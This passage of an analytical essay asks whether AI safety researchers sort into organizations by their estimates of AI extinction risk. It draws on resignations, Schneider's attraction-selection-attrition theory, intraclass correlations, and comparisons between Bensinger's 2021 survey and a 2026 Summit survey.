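That would be modest evidence of a pattern if the five were a random sample of moves, but El Observador listed people because they had issued public warnings. The list would leave out a researcher who was happy at Anthropic and moved to OpenAI for better pay, as well as anyone who had agreed not to criticize a former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement when he left OpenAI, but others may have signed. Mann's case is different because he and the group he left with founded Anthropic in 2021.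 Creating a new organization can widen the gap between organizations even if nobody moves between existing ones.

People's stated reasons for leaving also vary. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, citing surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization. Someone can object strongly to both and still think extinction is very unlikely. Richard Ngo said he found it hard to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world. That is closer to a belief about risk, but it doesn't include a probability.

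Journalists also differ on whom they count. Lichtenberg includes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, among the notable safety-motivated exits, but El Observador leaves him out because his farewell message didn't mention safety. Publicity is an even worse guide to how many people resign over safety. By Lichtenberg's figures, Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's similar post in 2024 drew 6.1 million and Sharma's in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. El Observador lists eight such resignations from 2024 and three from 2026, although anyone judging from the news would conclude that they had surged in 2026.

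### How alike colleagues are in other fields

In 1987 the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction–selection–attrition theory to explain why people who work together resemble each other. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them (attraction), organizations hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). Over time, this makes the people in an organization more alike.

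Schneider's theory predicts that variance within each organization will fall, but it predicts less about the field as a whole. Someone who leaves because they don't fit may join a competitor, which is sorting, or leave the field, which changes the overall distribution. Attraction and selection can likewise involve people already in the field or newcomers. Finding that colleagues are alike would therefore support the theory without showing that researchers had sorted themselves among existing organizations.

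Coxon's career only partly fits the theory. Anthropic's reputation attracted him, but he left over how the company was responding to the danger, even though he and the colleagues who replied to him agreed about the danger itself. People may therefore sort more by their views on what to do about AI than by how likely they think a catastrophe is. A survey that asked only for a probability would not detect this kind of sorting.

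In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested the theory on the personality profiles of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. They found that managers at the same organization resembled each other more than chance would predict. But with a sample this large, the result can be statistically significant even if organizations differ very little. Randomly assigning 13,000 people to 142 groups would put about 1.1% of the variance between groups, and a share of just 1.5% would be hard to attribute to chance.

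Intraclass correlations of roughly 0.05 to 0.20 are common in workplace surveys, many of which ask about conditions that colleagues share, such as the quality of their managers. Correlations for personality should usually be near the bottom of that range or below it, because people mostly bring their personalities with them to the job. Correlations for values and beliefs could be higher, because people can choose an employer for its outlook and then absorb more of that outlook at work.

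A reasonable first guess is that differences between organizations account for 10% of the variance in risk beliefs. If the standard deviation across the field is 24 percentage points, as it was among the guests of the 2026 Summit, organizations' averages would typically lie about 8 points from the field's average. Two colleagues would typically disagree only about 5% less than two people picked at random from the field. If the share were 20%, the averages would lie about 11 points from the field's, and colleagues would disagree about 11% less.

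After allowing for the yes-or-no answer, the letter's 8% is in this range, and the expert panel's finding that professions mostly gave similar forecasts is compatible with it. Bensinger's 61% is far above the range, which is possible in a small field where a few organizations formed around particular ideas about AI, as MIRI did. But the intraclass correlation fell to zero without MIRI, so 61% would be a poor guess for a field that now has many more organizations.

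### Why the 2021 and 2026 surveys are not a time series

The mean answer was 40% among the 43 usable answers to Bensinger's survey and 34% in the 2026 Summit's survey five years later. The standard deviation was about 29 points in the first survey and 24 in the second. These differences alone don't establish that the field became less worried or more united.

The 6-point fall from Bensinger's mean of 40% to the Summit's 34% is smaller than the effect of a single organization. Cutting MIRI's weight to its level in the 2020 survey lowers Bensinger's mean to 29%, which would make the Summit's figure a rise. The Summit's organizers didn't say how many guests worked at MIRI, so we can't tell from the data which comparison is better.

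The questions also differed. Bensinger's covered only harm from AI and had no deadline, while the Summit's covered any cause before 2100. Someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics could give a low answer to the first and a high one to the second. A commenter on Bensinger's post, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, collected such estimates in a database and warned that most aren't directly comparable.

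News reports make similar comparisons. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Nolan calls Hubinger's figure of more than 10% close to a result from AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of AI at 10%. But Hubinger's figure covers the next ten years, and the survey question had no deadline. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% must put the chance of extinction at any time at least as high, and may put it far higher.

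The organizations also changed between 2021 and 2026. More than half of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were in groups that no longer exist. Ten were at FHI, which closed in 2024, and five were technical researchers at MIRI, whose technical team closed the same year, according to McAleese's list. Neither survey tracked where those people went or whether they chose colleagues who shared their views, which would be useful evidence about sorting.

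Even if the averages and standard deviations had been identical, that wouldn't have been evidence of sorting, because two separate surveys can't distinguish job changes from turnover. Without knowing the 2026 respondents' employers, nobody can calculate a between-organization share to compare with the 61% from 2021.
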